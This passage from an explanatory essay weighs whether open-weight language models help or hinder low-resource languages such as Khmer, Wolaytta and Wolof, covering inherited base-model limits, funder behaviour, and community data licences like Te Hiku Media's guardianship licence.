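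Opponents reply that people with money, data and computing power can do more with the same free model. The study by Occhini and colleagues gives this some support. Languages with more data had more models, and so did languages spoken in places with more internet use, education and income, even after the researchers controlled for the amount of data. These are correlations, and a language with more models may also attract more data.

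A second worry is that every adapted model inherits choices the base model's developer made. The base model's tokenizer may split Khmer into far too many pieces, its default examples may be American, and it may repeat its developer's political line. It may also have almost no ability in Khmer. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, from the model family the latest SEA-LION is built on, scored 0.02 in Khmer on the translation test.

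The choice of base models is also fairly narrow. Latxa, Latam-GPT, Tucano 2 and the latest SEA-LION all started from models by American or Chinese companies. If those companies stopped publishing new weights, a project with only an old base to build on would gradually fall behind. Apertus and Mistral offer some protection as European alternatives.

Most of these objections apply at least as strongly to closed models. Nobody outside OpenAI can replace GPT-5.5's tokenizer or retrain its refusals, and a Khmer project can't build on the model because it can't download the weights. Inherited faults are therefore a reason to choose a base model carefully, but they don't show that speakers would be better off if developers kept their weights private.

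A better argument that open weights entrench the gap is that free models can discourage local work. Occhini and colleagues warn that funders may spend less on projects with speakers once large companies advertise models in hundreds of languages. A health ministry might see Wolaytta on a list of supported languages and cancel its own project, even though the model barely works in Wolaytta. Closed models can have the same effect. The best defence is to publish scores for each language.

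The case that open weights narrow the gap is strongest for absolute quality and for local control, at least where someone has the means to use it. Open weights seem to do less to bring other languages closer to English than the general progress of the best models does, including closed ones.

### Who owns language data?

If a lack of text and recordings holds a language back, the people who own such material have something valuable. The Gates Foundation, in a joint statement with AI companies and language groups, says it wants to "make non-proprietary data open to every builder".

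Some communities want more say over how others use their language data. The Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media, which recorded speakers to build speech recognition for their language, developed a licence named after *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. Users need permission, and their work is meant to benefit Māori. In Africa, the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence generally lets people in developing countries use the data freely, while others are expected to give something back to the community it came from.

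Neither licence is open in the usual sense, which would let anyone reuse the data for any purpose. The Gates Foundation's statement also calls for consent, local ownership and data sovereignty, but it doesn't address what happens when a community's idea of ownership includes the right to refuse a particular company. The word "non-proprietary" might exempt such data, or a funder might make openness a condition of its grants.

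The best argument for restrictions is that people with equal access to data don't benefit from it equally. If a Senegalese group publishes 1,000 hours of Wolof speech, a large American company can train on it within days and sell the result back to Senegal. The group may not be able to afford the computing time to do the same. A restrictive licence lets the group bargain for money, free access or computing power.

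Licences that restrict the use of speech recordings can also hurt the speakers they are meant to protect. The best models in small languages are currently closed ones from large companies. If those companies can't use the recordings, a Wolof-speaking patient may wait longer for a model that works in her language. Small laboratories elsewhere may also avoid the recordings because they can't afford a lawyer to explain the licence. Members of a community rarely all agree, so somebody has to decide who can give permission for a language with millions of speakers.

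Open weights make such licences harder to enforce, because it is difficult to prove from a model's parameters that its developer trained on a particular recording, and nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded. A licence that forbids republishing would also keep the data out of fully open models, whose developers promise to publish everything they trained on.

A community can set different terms for different data. It could publish a test set so anyone can measure how well models handle its language, and license the much larger training collection case by case. Public broadcasts and government documents could be open, while recordings of elders or religious ceremonies stayed under the community's control. This would give outside developers less data than they want, but would let speakers check the companies' claims without giving up their bargaining power.
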